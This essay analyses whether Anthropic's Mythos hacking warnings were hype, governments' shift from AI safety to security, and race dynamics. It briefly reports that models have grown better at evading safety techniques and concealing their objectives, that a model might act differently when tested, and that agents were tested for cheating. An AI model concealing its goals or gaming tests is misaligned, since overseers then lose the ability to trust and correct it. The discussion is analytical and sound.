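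### Could Mythos do what Anthropic said?

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus responded the day after the April announcement with *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*. He objected that the testers had switched off sandboxing, a defense that confines a program so that it can't harm the rest of the computer. He added that freely available models could already do a fair amount of what Mythos did, and that Mythos was only incrementally better than other recent models.

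The British institute's results partly support the first objection. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the AI Security Institute reported that the model succeeded on 73 per cent of expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which it estimates would take people 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. But nobody was defending the simulated network, and the model wasn't penalised for actions that would have set off alarms. The institute therefore couldn't say whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended system.

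The most thorough public review is Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It combined about 15 benchmarks, which mostly measure how well a model builds exploits, and found that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. One of the tests that contributed most to this result had standard software defenses switched on, so disabled defenses can't explain the whole jump. Some skeptics had pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about as well, but Epoch AI found that some of those comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners.

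The evidence about freely available models is weaker than it first looked. *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, by the computer scientist Cal Newport, cites an experiment in which all eight open models tested found a flaw that Anthropic had used to show off Mythos. It also lists a similar report by the head of the AI company Hugging Face as a separate finding. A reader replied that both came from one experiment by the security company AISLE, and quoted AISLE's caveat that it had given the models the faulty code directly, often with a hint about what to look for. AISLE regarded their performance as an upper bound on what they could do alone, since recognizing a flaw in a short passage is much easier than finding that passage in a large program.

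Still, Epoch AI agrees with the skeptics that Mythos may not have been a large advance in finding flaws. Newport notes that Anthropic had already reported more than 500 previously unknown vulnerabilities found with Opus 4.6. The number of publicly recorded serious vulnerabilities at 21 notable organizations was 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May, but Anthropic had just given software companies up to $100 million in credits to look for flaws. Older models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had spent as much on using them.

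Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected that Anthropic had not published false-positive rates. A tool that reports thousands of flaws is of little use if most of them aren't real, because people have to check each report. Users' experience partly answers this objection. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, received reports of one real vulnerability, of low severity, and four false positives. Their lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos was better than earlier tools. But the curl maintainers and the internet company Cloudflare both said there weren't many false positives.

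These statements are compatible. Four false alarms are few for a large program, but they outnumber the real findings if earlier tools have left only one flaw to find. In a neglected program with 100 flaws, the same four would hardly matter. Mythos can often build a working exploit too, which is good evidence that a flaw is real. Khlaaf was right that outsiders needed the false-alarm rate to judge Anthropic's claim in April. The later reports suggest that the rate was lower than for earlier models, but they rest on a few users' impressions rather than a measurement.

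Anthropic's claim about exploits has therefore held up better than its claim about discovery. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, May 2026) described the model's skill at building exploits as one of the company's primary reasons for restricting it. But the thousands of newly found flaws were easier to turn into a headline, though they are weaker evidence of a leap in capability.

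### Did the June release show that the warning was false?

Marcus returned to the subject in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, when Anthropic released Fable 5. He points out that the company's valuation had jumped after the April warning, and that Anthropic stopped calling the model too dangerous just as businesses began to limit their spending on AI. He calls this routine "Scare, hype, release" and compares it with the release of GPT-2.

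The dates are suggestive, but they could also fit a sincere warning. A company that believed its warning would still want to sell the model once it could do so safely. Anthropic had said in April that it wanted to do this, and that it would first test new safeguards on a less dangerous model. Dianne Na Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, told Nolan that the company released Fable 5 because it had become more confident in its safeguards.

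Marcus also notes that the world has not ended. That would count against the warning if Anthropic had put the full cyber abilities of Mythos on sale, but it had given them only to vetted partners. We would expect a summer without a disaster whether the model was harmless or the restrictions worked.

The announcement of June 2 is harder to explain, because Anthropic wrote that the necessary safeguards did not exist and then released the model a week later. The most likely explanation is that it was describing two kinds of safeguard. To offer everyone Mythos-level help with security, it would need filters precise enough to tell a defender from an attacker. For Fable 5 it used less precise filters that block both, and Penn acknowledged that they would also block some harmless requests. If so, the announcement is consistent with the release, but a reader of the announcement would not have expected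 a public release within days. This explanation does not show that the less precise filters are strong enough, though Anthropic said it had tested them extensively against attempts to get around them.

Defenders of Anthropic can also point to the revenue it gave up by keeping its best model off the market for nine weeks. The direct cost looks small, since even if partners used all $100 million in credits, that would be about 0.6 per cent of its $16.3 billion in revenue for the first half of 2026. The credits also introduced large companies to a product they would later have to pay for. Lost sales to other customers may have been far larger, but public figures don't show how much they were worth or how much of that money Anthropic collected later.

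### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, had made a different accusation in October 2025, six months before the Mythos announcement. He said Anthropic was spreading fear as part of a strategy of regulatory capture, which means getting the government to write rules that favor one's company. If the public thinks AI is very dangerous, it may accept rules that rich laboratories can afford to follow but start-ups can't.

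Tests of Mythos address only half of this accusation. They show that at least one of Anthropic's later warnings was about a real ability, so the company wasn't merely spreading fear in that case. But a company can warn of a real danger and still ask for rules that suit it. The California law that Anthropic endorsed in September 2025 puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Those duties apply to Anthropic but not to most start-ups, so the endorsement doesn't fit well with an attempt to keep small rivals out.

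Anthropic hasn't gained much favor with the federal government either. In February 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to stop using its technology after it refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company warned in its share prospectus of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" over its views on safety. This suggests that warning about AI was not an easy way to win influence in Washington, but it doesn't prove that Anthropic never had that aim.

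### What customers and investors were buying

Anthropic's rising value is weak evidence that claims of danger work as advertising, because a company whose revenue grew as fast as Anthropic's would have become much more valuable whatever it said about danger. Tech Trenches puts its value at $183 billion in September 2025, $380 billion when it dropped its promise to pause and $965 billion when it filed to sell shares. Most of the increase therefore came in the months around the Mythos announcement, but revenue in the first half of 2026 was also 14 times what it had been a year earlier, according to figures in EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Potential AI Harms and Business Costs* (2026).

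Analysts mostly gave ordinary reasons for optimism. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credited the company's lead largely to its early focus on business customers. In Fried's *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (2026), the investor Tomasz Tunguz bases the case for a high price on fast growth, high margins and an operating profit. The case against it, he says, is that Anthropic has promised to buy $637 billion of computing while its customers are free to leave. The April warning may still have had an effect, by bringing in some of the customers behind the company's growth.

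Anthropic benefits commercially from a reputation for safety, which is different from a reputation for danger. Amodei has told Fortune that safety and sales support each other because businesses value trust and reliability. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* calls safety "central to its brand" and, in the same answer, treats misbehaving AI as a threat to the investment. Failures could lead to lawsuits, tighter regulation, slower adoption and a loss of customers' trust. A bank may like a supplier known for being careful and still be alarmed to hear that the product might act against the bank's interests.

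On the cover of its October 26 prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic describes its legal form, a public benefit corporation, as consistent with its commitment to AI safety. Inside, it warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The list of risks fills about 94 of roughly 300 pages, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic also told investors that its dispute with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay purchases or demand more protection in their contracts. The dispute came from limits Anthropic had set on the use of its models, so these risks result from acting on safety concerns and not merely from talking about them.

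Anthropic seems to have thought that too much talk of danger would put investors off. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that the company's prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly, treats alignment problems as mostly routine, and plays down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, because the company wants to sound normal. A prospectus is a poor place to look for a sales pitch based on danger, since companies list risks there partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Even so, a company that thought extinction was good advertising could have said much more about it there.

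Experiments could separate these effects better than share prices can, and some have measured how warnings affect the public. In a 2025 study by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain read different kinds of headlines about AI. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. This answers another common criticism of such warnings, that they distract from present problems. The study doesn't show whether frightened readers are more likely to buy the product. A researcher could test that by giving two groups of corporate buyers the same test scores for a model, telling only one group that the developer had withheld it as dangerous, and comparing what they would pay.

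### How to tell a warning from a sales pitch

An honest warning is most convincing when it comes with something that a company with an ordinary model would be unlikely to offer. Anthropic partly did this for the flaws that nobody had yet fixed. Describing them would have helped attackers, so for many of them it published a cryptographic hash of the details, which is a short code calculated from the text. When Anthropic later reveals the text, anyone can recalculate the code and check that the text hasn't changed. Outsiders could not verify the flaws in April, but the hashes made it very hard for Anthropic to invent them afterwards.

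A claim is also easier to trust when the people who check it have nothing to gain from it. The British institute's tests are useful partly for this reason and partly because the institute published the model's failures. Reports from Glasswing partners deserve somewhat less weight. Palo Alto Networks said that advanced models had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks, but it sells security products and was receiving free access to Mythos. The curl maintainer's disappointing result is more persuasive because it didn't help Anthropic's sales.

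Some warnings also make the product less attractive. Anthropic admits in its prospectus that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment may decline. A warning that a model is very good at hacking needs more outside evidence than these admissions do, because the company would benefit from making it even if it were only partly true.

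In April, Anthropic said that it needed to "make progress" on safeguards but didn't say how much, which made the June release much harder to judge. It could have promised to release a Mythos-class model only after outside experts had spent a fixed number of hours trying and failing to get dangerous help past its filters. Marcus and Anthropic could then have argued about whether the safeguards had passed that test by June 9, instead of about why the company had changed its mind.

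## How governments moved from AI safety to security and competition

When Anthropic warned about Mythos in April 2026, it also called for the United States and its allies to keep a decisive lead in AI. The British and American governments had already moved toward that position. Each had set up an AI Safety Institute around the time of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, but by June 2025 both had dropped "safety" from their institutes' names.

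### From Bletchley to two new names

Britain launched its institute at the Bletchley summit. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* described the launch as part of a collaboration on safety testing between world leaders and AI companies. In the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity". Sputnik, the first satellite, had alarmed Americans because the Soviet Union launched it, but Donelan was describing a surprise that all countries shared.

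The institute took over the safety research of an earlier government taskforce. According to *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (Markson, 2023), the ministry kept the taskforce's other jobs of finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening Britain's AI capabilities. The government separated testing from promotion, but it expected safer AI to lead to wider adoption. In the United States, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo likewise said that "safety fosters innovation" when her department published its own institute's strategy in 2024.

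Attitudes had changed by February 2025, when France hosted the third summit in the series and called it the AI Action Summit. Vice President JD Vance told the delegates that the AI future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". Britain and the United States both declined to sign the summit's declaration. Three days after Vance spoke, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

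### What the new mandates kept, added and dropped

The British changes come from the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* and Kyle's statement to Parliament ten days later, *AI Security Institute* (2025). The new American remit comes from the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025).

| Subject | Britain, 2023 to 2025 | United States, 2023 to 2025 |
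|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Kept, now the main focus | Kept, as "demonstrable risks" |
| Testing companies' models | Kept | Kept, by voluntary agreement |
| Loss of human control | Kept in Kyle's statement, missing from the press release | Missing from the new remit |
| Bias and rights | Bias dropped | Human rights no longer mentioned |
| Crime | Team on fraud and child sexual abuse added | No such team |
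| Rival states | Call for democracies to keep "leadership in AI" added | Tests of adversaries' AI and of "the state of international AI competition" added |
| Regulation | No power to regulate in 2023 | Duty added to resist "burdensome" foreign rules |

Kyle insisted the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had concentrated on security from the start. That is fair for weapons and hacking. But in 2023 the government listed biased outputs and discrimination among the institute's early subjects for testing, and in 2025 it announced that the institute would not focus on bias. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* quoted a critic who was "deeply concerned" by this change. Kyle replied in effect that other government programs dealt with bias.

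Deepak P. (2024) had warned a year earlier in *AI Safety* that the word "safety" could protect harmful products. In his example, an AI system rejects a job applicant for reasons linked to race or gender. The software has not malfunctioned and nobody has hacked it, so a government that looks only for visible failures could call it safe. Britain made that outcome more likely by narrowing the institute's remit to security, unless its other programs catch such cases.

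By contrast, the British government still acknowledged the originators' main worry. Kyle told Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and that the institute would be critical to dealing with this. The institute has kept working on risks from the models, for example by testing in 2026 whether AI agents cheat.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 listed a model's ability to evade human control as a danger. Lutnick's remit for CAISI leaves this out. Lutnick did tell the center to look for "covert, malicious behavior", but only in adversaries' systems. The deception that Yudkowsky and colleagues warned about in 2010 could arise in a machine built in any country. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 still called for research on how to understand and control AI systems.

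Observers disagreed about how much the American change mattered. *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (MacKenzie) includes a statement welcoming "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics* (Carvao, 2025) describes the change as a turn from reducing long-term risks toward speed and global competitiveness. The center's staff could keep running many of the same tests, which supports the first view. But they now also had to measure America's lead over its rivals, and a test showing that an American model is dangerously capable is a favorable result for that purpose.

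### Testing returns as a matter of security

In January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's order and made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". In 2026, as models became better at hacking, his administration took more interest in testing them. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would let the center examine models before release. The center had also renegotiated its older agreements to fit its new instructions. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) treated the increased testing as a partial return to the earlier policy.

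On June 2 Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. He acknowledged in it that advanced AI brings "new national security considerations" but rejected "overly burdensome regulation" (White House). He also promised a cybersecurity effort that would improve both national security and "our global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2026). The order told the National Security Agency to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities and invited companies to submit their strongest models up to 30 days before release (SecureWorld, *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models*, 2026). An earlier draft had asked for 90 days (Defense One, *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order*, 2026).

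Outsiders have had trouble learning the results of this work. The White House finished a voluntary testing framework in August but still had not published it in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). In November the Associated Press reported that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Officials had also asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The details of a hacking test may be kept secret for good reasons, but if the center publishes nothing, only the government and the companies know whether a model passed.

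By then the center had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. On September 29 Trump had made "super intelligence" the executive branch's preferred term for AI, and leaders from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia had signed a White House accord that used it. Lawler (2026), in *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding*, links the change to fears in Washington and Silicon Valley that a public backlash would hold the technology back. Trump complained that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. According to IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI ‘superintelligence’* (2026), he also backed industry self-regulation and pledged to stay ahead of China when he announced the change.

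Nvidia's chief executive now calls data centers "super intelligence factories". This is dilution for the sake of advertising, since the word now covers products that don't meet Bostrom's definition. Trump did not cite the danger of superintelligence as a reason to build it, so this isn't inversion. Terrill (2026), in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, notes that some experts consider the term more aspirational than accurate. The public has so far resisted the change. In a YouGov poll that week, 53 per cent thought "artificial intelligence" was the better term and 9 per cent preferred the new one.

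### The argument that a rival must not have it first

Countries would compete over AI even without concerns about AI safety. China announced in 2017 that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030, and the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, before ChatGPT was released. But people who feared superintelligence gave governments a stronger reason to compete. They argued that if advanced AI is as dangerous as its critics believe, a hostile state must not have it first.

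Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known version of this argument in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays he published in June 2024. He had worked at OpenAI on the team that studied how to control AI systems smarter than people, and the company had fired him that April. He argued as follows:

1. AI could match the best human researchers by about 2027, and automated research could then produce superintelligence within a year or so.
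2. Superintelligence would give a state a decisive military advantage over every other state.
3. China could catch up, partly by stealing American models and research, because the laboratories protected them so badly.
4. Nobody yet knew how to control machines much smarter than people, and a laboratory racing neck and neck with a rival would have no time to find out.
5. So the United States and its allies should secure the laboratories, bring them into a government-led project, and build a lead large enough to spend some of it on safety.

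Aschenbrenner still took the original warning seriously. He wanted America to have a lead of years instead of months so that it could slow down at the most dangerous point, and he hoped eventually to offer China a share of the benefits in return for accepting limits. But he used the danger to argue for a national race, which Yudkowsky and colleagues had wanted to avoid through international cooperation. By the four-question test, his argument is an inversion.

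The race model of Armstrong and colleagues partly supports him, because a larger lead lets the leader be more cautious. In the model, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity between rivals (*s* = Δ/*e*). But announcing a race may make the rivals more hostile. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5. If it increases its lead to 0.3 but enmity rises to 0.9, safety falls to 0.33.

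As at OpenAI's founding, the fear of a machine that nobody can control calls for more time, while the fear of the wrong people controlling it can justify competing. An invented example shows how to weigh these fears. Suppose that development at a cautious pace carries a 10 per cent risk of extinction and, if people survive, a 50 per cent chance that the rival gets there first. Racing raises the risk of extinction to 30 per cent but cuts the rival's chance to 20 per cent. If extinction counts as a loss of 1 and a rival's victory as a loss of *v*, the expected losses are

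cautious pace: 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.5 × *v* = 0.10 + 0.45*v*

racing: 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.2 × *v* = 0.30 + 0.14*v*

Racing is better only if *v*, how bad the rival's victory would be relative to human extinction, is above about 0.65. If racing raised the risk of extinction only to 15 per cent, the threshold would be about 0.18. People who agree about China can therefore disagree about racing because they disagree about how hard alignment is.

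Someone who accepts Aschenbrenner's first four steps can still reject the fifth. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang agreed that superintelligence could give one state dominance over the others, but concluded that an American crash program would be a mistake because China would have strong reason to sabotage it before it succeeded.

Developers adopted the argument too, though they asked for different things. In a Washington Post article in July 2024, Altman presented the future as a choice between democratic and authoritarian AI. In March 2025 OpenAI cited competition with China when it asked the White House to protect AI companies from state regulations. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies develop AI quickly and keep advanced chips from its adversaries. In January 2025 he and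 Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, argued for chip controls in the Wall Street Journal. Chip controls slow at least one competitor, so they fit the originators' advice better than lighter regulation does, but they may also make an agreement with China harder to reach.

It is much harder to show that any of this changed what governments did. In November 2024 a congressional commission on China made a "Manhattan Project-like" program to build AGI its first recommendation. The proposal resembles Aschenbrenner's, but a commission whose job is to study competition with China might have recommended it anyway. Vance and Lutnick did not need Aschenbrenner's case for racing, which depends on taking seriously the fears about safety that they dismissed.

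### How this differs from the German takeover

Some of the stages that Bohn and colleagues found in the German nuclear debate recur here. Vance attacked the credibility of people who worried about safety, and Lutnick claimed that earlier officials had used national security as a "guise" for censorship and regulation. Both governments then raised other concerns that can conflict with caution, such as growth and foreign adversaries. People who fear superintelligence and people who fear China also formed an alliance, since both can support tighter security at laboratories.

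The British and American governments mostly didn't disguise their move away from safety. German supporters of nuclear power could keep the word *Sicherheit*, which means both safety and security, but the two governments had to rename their institutes, and journalists noticed at once. The Trump administration treated the word "safety" as a liability and dropped it. Britain came closer to disguising the shift when Kyle presented the institute's narrower remit as no change, but he also said openly what the institute would stop doing.

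The last stage, in which the old meaning disappears, is incomplete. Britain still studies loss of control, and the American government resumed testing models when it became alarmed by their hacking abilities. Aschenbrenner and Amodei, who turned the warning into an argument for racing, had both worked on AI safety rather than opposed it. In their case, the change looks more like drift than takeover, while in Vance's it was an ordinary political disagreement.

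### Did AI safety take its words from engineers?

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) accuse the AI safety field itself of taking over other people's ideas. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, they argue that AI companies and safety organizations borrowed the vocabulary of safety engineering, the discipline applied to nuclear plants and aircraft, and stripped it of its meaning. They call this "safety revisionism" and say it helps companies sell systems that would fail the traditional tests to the armed forces.

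One of their examples is the safety case, which in engineering is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Society first decides how much risk it will accept, and the safety case must then show that the system stays within that limit. They object that Google DeepMind's safety framework reverses this order by using a safety case to set the target for its safeguards.

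They also object that developers rarely put a number on acceptable risk. An engineer can require a protective system to fail no more than once in every 10,000 times it is needed, the minimum for the strictest of the four standard reliability levels. Anthropic and others instead talk about showing that a model won't cause a "large-scale catastrophe", but they don't define the phrase or say how unlikely such a catastrophe has to be.

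"Red-teaming" is another example. In computer security it means staging a realistic attack to see whether an organization can detect it and respond. In AI it usually means trying to get harmful answers out of a model so that its developer can adjust the safeguards. Khlaaf and Myers West think this is closer to what engineers call stress testing, and that it proves little unless the testers know where the system will be used. Aviation regulators, for instance, certify particular aircraft designs under specific rules and have no test for vehicles in general.

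AI safety researchers have a good reply to much of this. Khlaaf and Myers West themselves write that safety includes preventing harm "due to the system intent itself", and alignment research is largely an attempt to do that. A general-purpose model also has no single setting to certify it for. An engineer can estimate how often a valve will fail from the record of similar valves, but nobody has such a record for a machine that might behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, so a precise failure rate would be hard to believe. Researchers who write about safety cases for AI, including Krueger and his co-authors in 2024, borrowed the method openly because they wanted to require developers to argue that a system was safe before using it.

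The paper also groups together people with very different views. It cites Hendrycks and Schmidt among those who use an arms race to justify faster adoption, although they warned against a crash program, and MIRI wants development to stop. Its dismissal of dangerous capabilities as speculative is hard to defend now that Mythos Preview has completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in the British institute's tests. The criticism is strongest where a developer sells a model for a specific military job, because the model can be tested for that setting, and a high score on general questions can't show that it will identify targets correctly.

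### Starr's answer to "how safe is safe enough?"

Khlaaf and Myers West base their alternative on the work of Chauncey Starr, an engineer on the Manhattan Project and later in nuclear power. In a 1969 article in *Science*, Starr tried to infer how much risk society accepts by comparing deaths from existing activities with the benefits people get from them. He concluded that people accept roughly a thousand times more risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from those imposed on them, such as living near a power plant. Critics answered that a risk isn't acceptable just because people put up with it, since they may not know about it or may be unable to avoid it.

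For nuclear power, Starr later proposed an upper limit of 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year, or 100 per million people, which is about the level of risk that people normally accept in routine living. Khlaaf and Myers West quote his much stricter design target as both 10⁻⁸ and 0.1 deaths a year per million people, but 10⁻⁸ is 0.01 per million. The smaller figure is probably right, because Starr described the target as about one-hundredth of the minimal risk from natural hazards, which his earlier work put at roughly one death per million people a year. In a country of 100 million, the upper limit would allow 10,000 deaths a year, and the target, at the smaller figure, would allow one.

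These limits are far stricter than anything in the argument for racing. A 1 per cent chance of human extinction in a given year gives each person a 10⁻² risk of death, which is 100 times Starr's upper limit even without counting the loss of future generations. A developer who believes in such a risk can't use Starr to justify taking it.

Starr also thought that technical experts in a democracy should estimate the risks and let society judge whether to accept them. He regarded experts making that judgment themselves as a sign of autocracy. Khlaaf and Myers West apply this argument to AI companies that choose their own risk thresholds, and they consider it ironic that the companies do so in the name of keeping democracies ahead.

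### Anthropic against the Defense Department

In 2026 Anthropic, which wanted democracies to lead in AI, came into conflict with the US government. The Department of Defense had given the company a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, and its Claude models were in use on classified networks. The department then demanded the right to use them for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he supported using AI to defend democracies but that existing models weren't reliable enough for such weapons.

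On February 27 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage or spy on military systems. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department, which Altman said respected similar limits. Anthropic sued in March, and later that month a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures.

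The government had a serious argument that elected officials and the law should decide how a country defends itself, and that a private supplier able to veto military uses has power nobody voted to give it. Starr's principle seems to support this argument, but it also supports Anthropic's warning about reliability, because it is the expert's job to tell officials how often a machine will fail. Congress had not debated how much risk from autonomous weapons the public would accept, so the choice was between limits set by a company and a demand made by the executive branch.

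The dispute shows what can happen to a safety limit once "security" is the official aim. Anthropic had presented its limits as a way to keep AI trustworthy in war, and the government treated the company that insisted on them as the security risk. Hegseth did not cite the danger of superintelligence, so he was not turning the original warning against its purpose. The dispute is also evidence against the view that developers invoke democracy only to win contracts, since Anthropic risked losing a large one.

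### Britain's call for human control

On November 30, 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that the world might be close to the point where AI improves itself without human direction, which is nearly what Good described in 1965. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on the subject.

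The proposal reverses part of the change since Bletchley. It puts loss of control back at the center of British policy, to be addressed through an agreement between states, including rivals such as China, a G20 member. Burnham could draw on an institute that had kept studying the problem under its new name. The UK government's *AI Security Institute* page now places it in the Cabinet Office and gives its mission as equipping governments with "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI".

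So far the compact is only a proposal. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, although a parliamentary committee called for a law in September. That order makes sense if a country acting alone would only drive developers elsewhere, but it also lets Britain delay binding rules until other governments agree. The American government, whose companies build most of the leading models, would have to accept independent checks, and in June it asked those companies only for a month of voluntary early access.

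## What the originators foresaw, and what silence and careful wording achieved

Fifteen years before Burnham called for humans to keep control of AI, *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) considered whether talking about a danger could make it worse. It catalogued the ways in which true information can do harm. Some are obvious, such as publishing the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. A subtler one is the attention hazard, in which people increase a risk merely by drawing attention to ideas that are already public. Someone who wants to do harm has many methods to choose from, and experts who publicly discuss the worst ones save that person a long search. For example, a country that constantly talks about defending itself against viruses gives its enemies a reason to think that viruses would work.

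Anyone who warns that a machine could be powerful enough to kill everybody is also telling people how powerful its owner might become. The warning about superintelligence drew people to AI, most of whom did not want to hurt anyone. Musk, for example, invested in DeepMind soon after Hassabis had warned him over lunch. In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up AGI. He credited Yudkowsky with interesting many people in it, helping DeepMind get funding and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing a critic, and he was not involved in DeepMind's funding. He was in a better position to explain his own decision to start OpenAI, but in his 2015 email to Musk he gave a different reason, that someone other than Google should build AI first.

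### The originator's dilemma

The originators of a warning can keep quiet to avoid the risk of recruiting people who will build the thing they fear, but they then give up the researchers, donors and officials who might have helped them.

Suppose that 100,000 people read a book about the danger of AI. Fifty of them become safety researchers, and each lowers the risk of disaster by 0.02 percentage points, for a total of one point. Two others start AI laboratories, and each raises the risk by 0.4 points. Overall, the book lowers the risk by 0.2 points, but with a third founder it would raise the risk by 0.2 points. The author can't choose the readers, and the result depends on what two or three of them do. If somebody else would soon have published the same warning, both effects shrink and the decision to publish matters less.

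Silence can also backfire. Bostrom pointed out that secrets have a special allure, and that *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright, became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. He conceded that studying existential risk might "do more harm than good", but wrote, without offering an estimate, that "one likes to believe" such work reduces risk on balance. He published *Superintelligence* three years later, so he evidently decided that speaking was worth the risk.

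### Warnings dated before the event

Scott Alexander's *Should AI Be Open?*, published in December 2015, days after OpenAI launched, criticized its plan to share its work with everyone. Alexander imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests an AI until he is sure it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral has the advantage because he skips the tests. The hope had been that the best researchers would all join Dr. Good, but if Dr. Good publishes his designs, Dr. Amoral can download and run them while Dr. Good is still testing. Alexander accepted that openness would be useful if AI improved slowly and was easy to control, since it would keep any one owner from gaining too much power, but he thought this benefit too small to justify the risk.

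Alexander also noticed that OpenAI's backers included people who had read Bostrom and were deeply worried about AI. He suspected competition had become so intense that careful people felt they had to gamble to get ahead, and he called the project "more like an act of desperation". This nearly describes an inversion, but he was interpreting a recent event, not predicting one.

Alexander's essay soon reached OpenAI's founders. Hassabis sent Musk the January 2016 warning about openness, though an earlier version of the court record concealed his name. Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reprints the message from the trial record. Hassabis told Musk that open-sourcing AI was no "panacea" and might increase the risk to the world, and he linked to Alexander's essay. Musk passed the message on to Sutskever, who summarized Alexander's argument accurately and then gave his answer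 about sharing less later on. Musk replied "Yup" less than an hour after Hassabis had written.

The founders took the warning as a reason to become secretive later, and in the meantime they stayed open and kept competing. Hassabis also stood to gain if OpenAI became less open, since by Sutskever's account openness was helping his rival recruit. When Musk sued, OpenAI (2024) quoted the exchange to show that he had agreed to the company becoming less open. The main text of its post cuts off Sutskever's sentence just before the remark about recruitment. OpenAI did become less open, as Alexander had wanted, but secrecy also protects a company from competitors, so the change is weak evidence that the warning had any effect.

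Others developed the point about openness. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2016) distinguished kinds of openness that seemed helpful, such as openness about safety measures and goals, from openness about source code and science. He warned that openness about code and science could make the race so close that no one could win it while using any safety method. O'Reilly's *Four short links* passed his abstract on to programmers in May 2016. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, a 2017 forum post, argued that a close competitor made DeepMind more dangerous, and that OpenAI's published results would help create more competitors, some less committed to safety.

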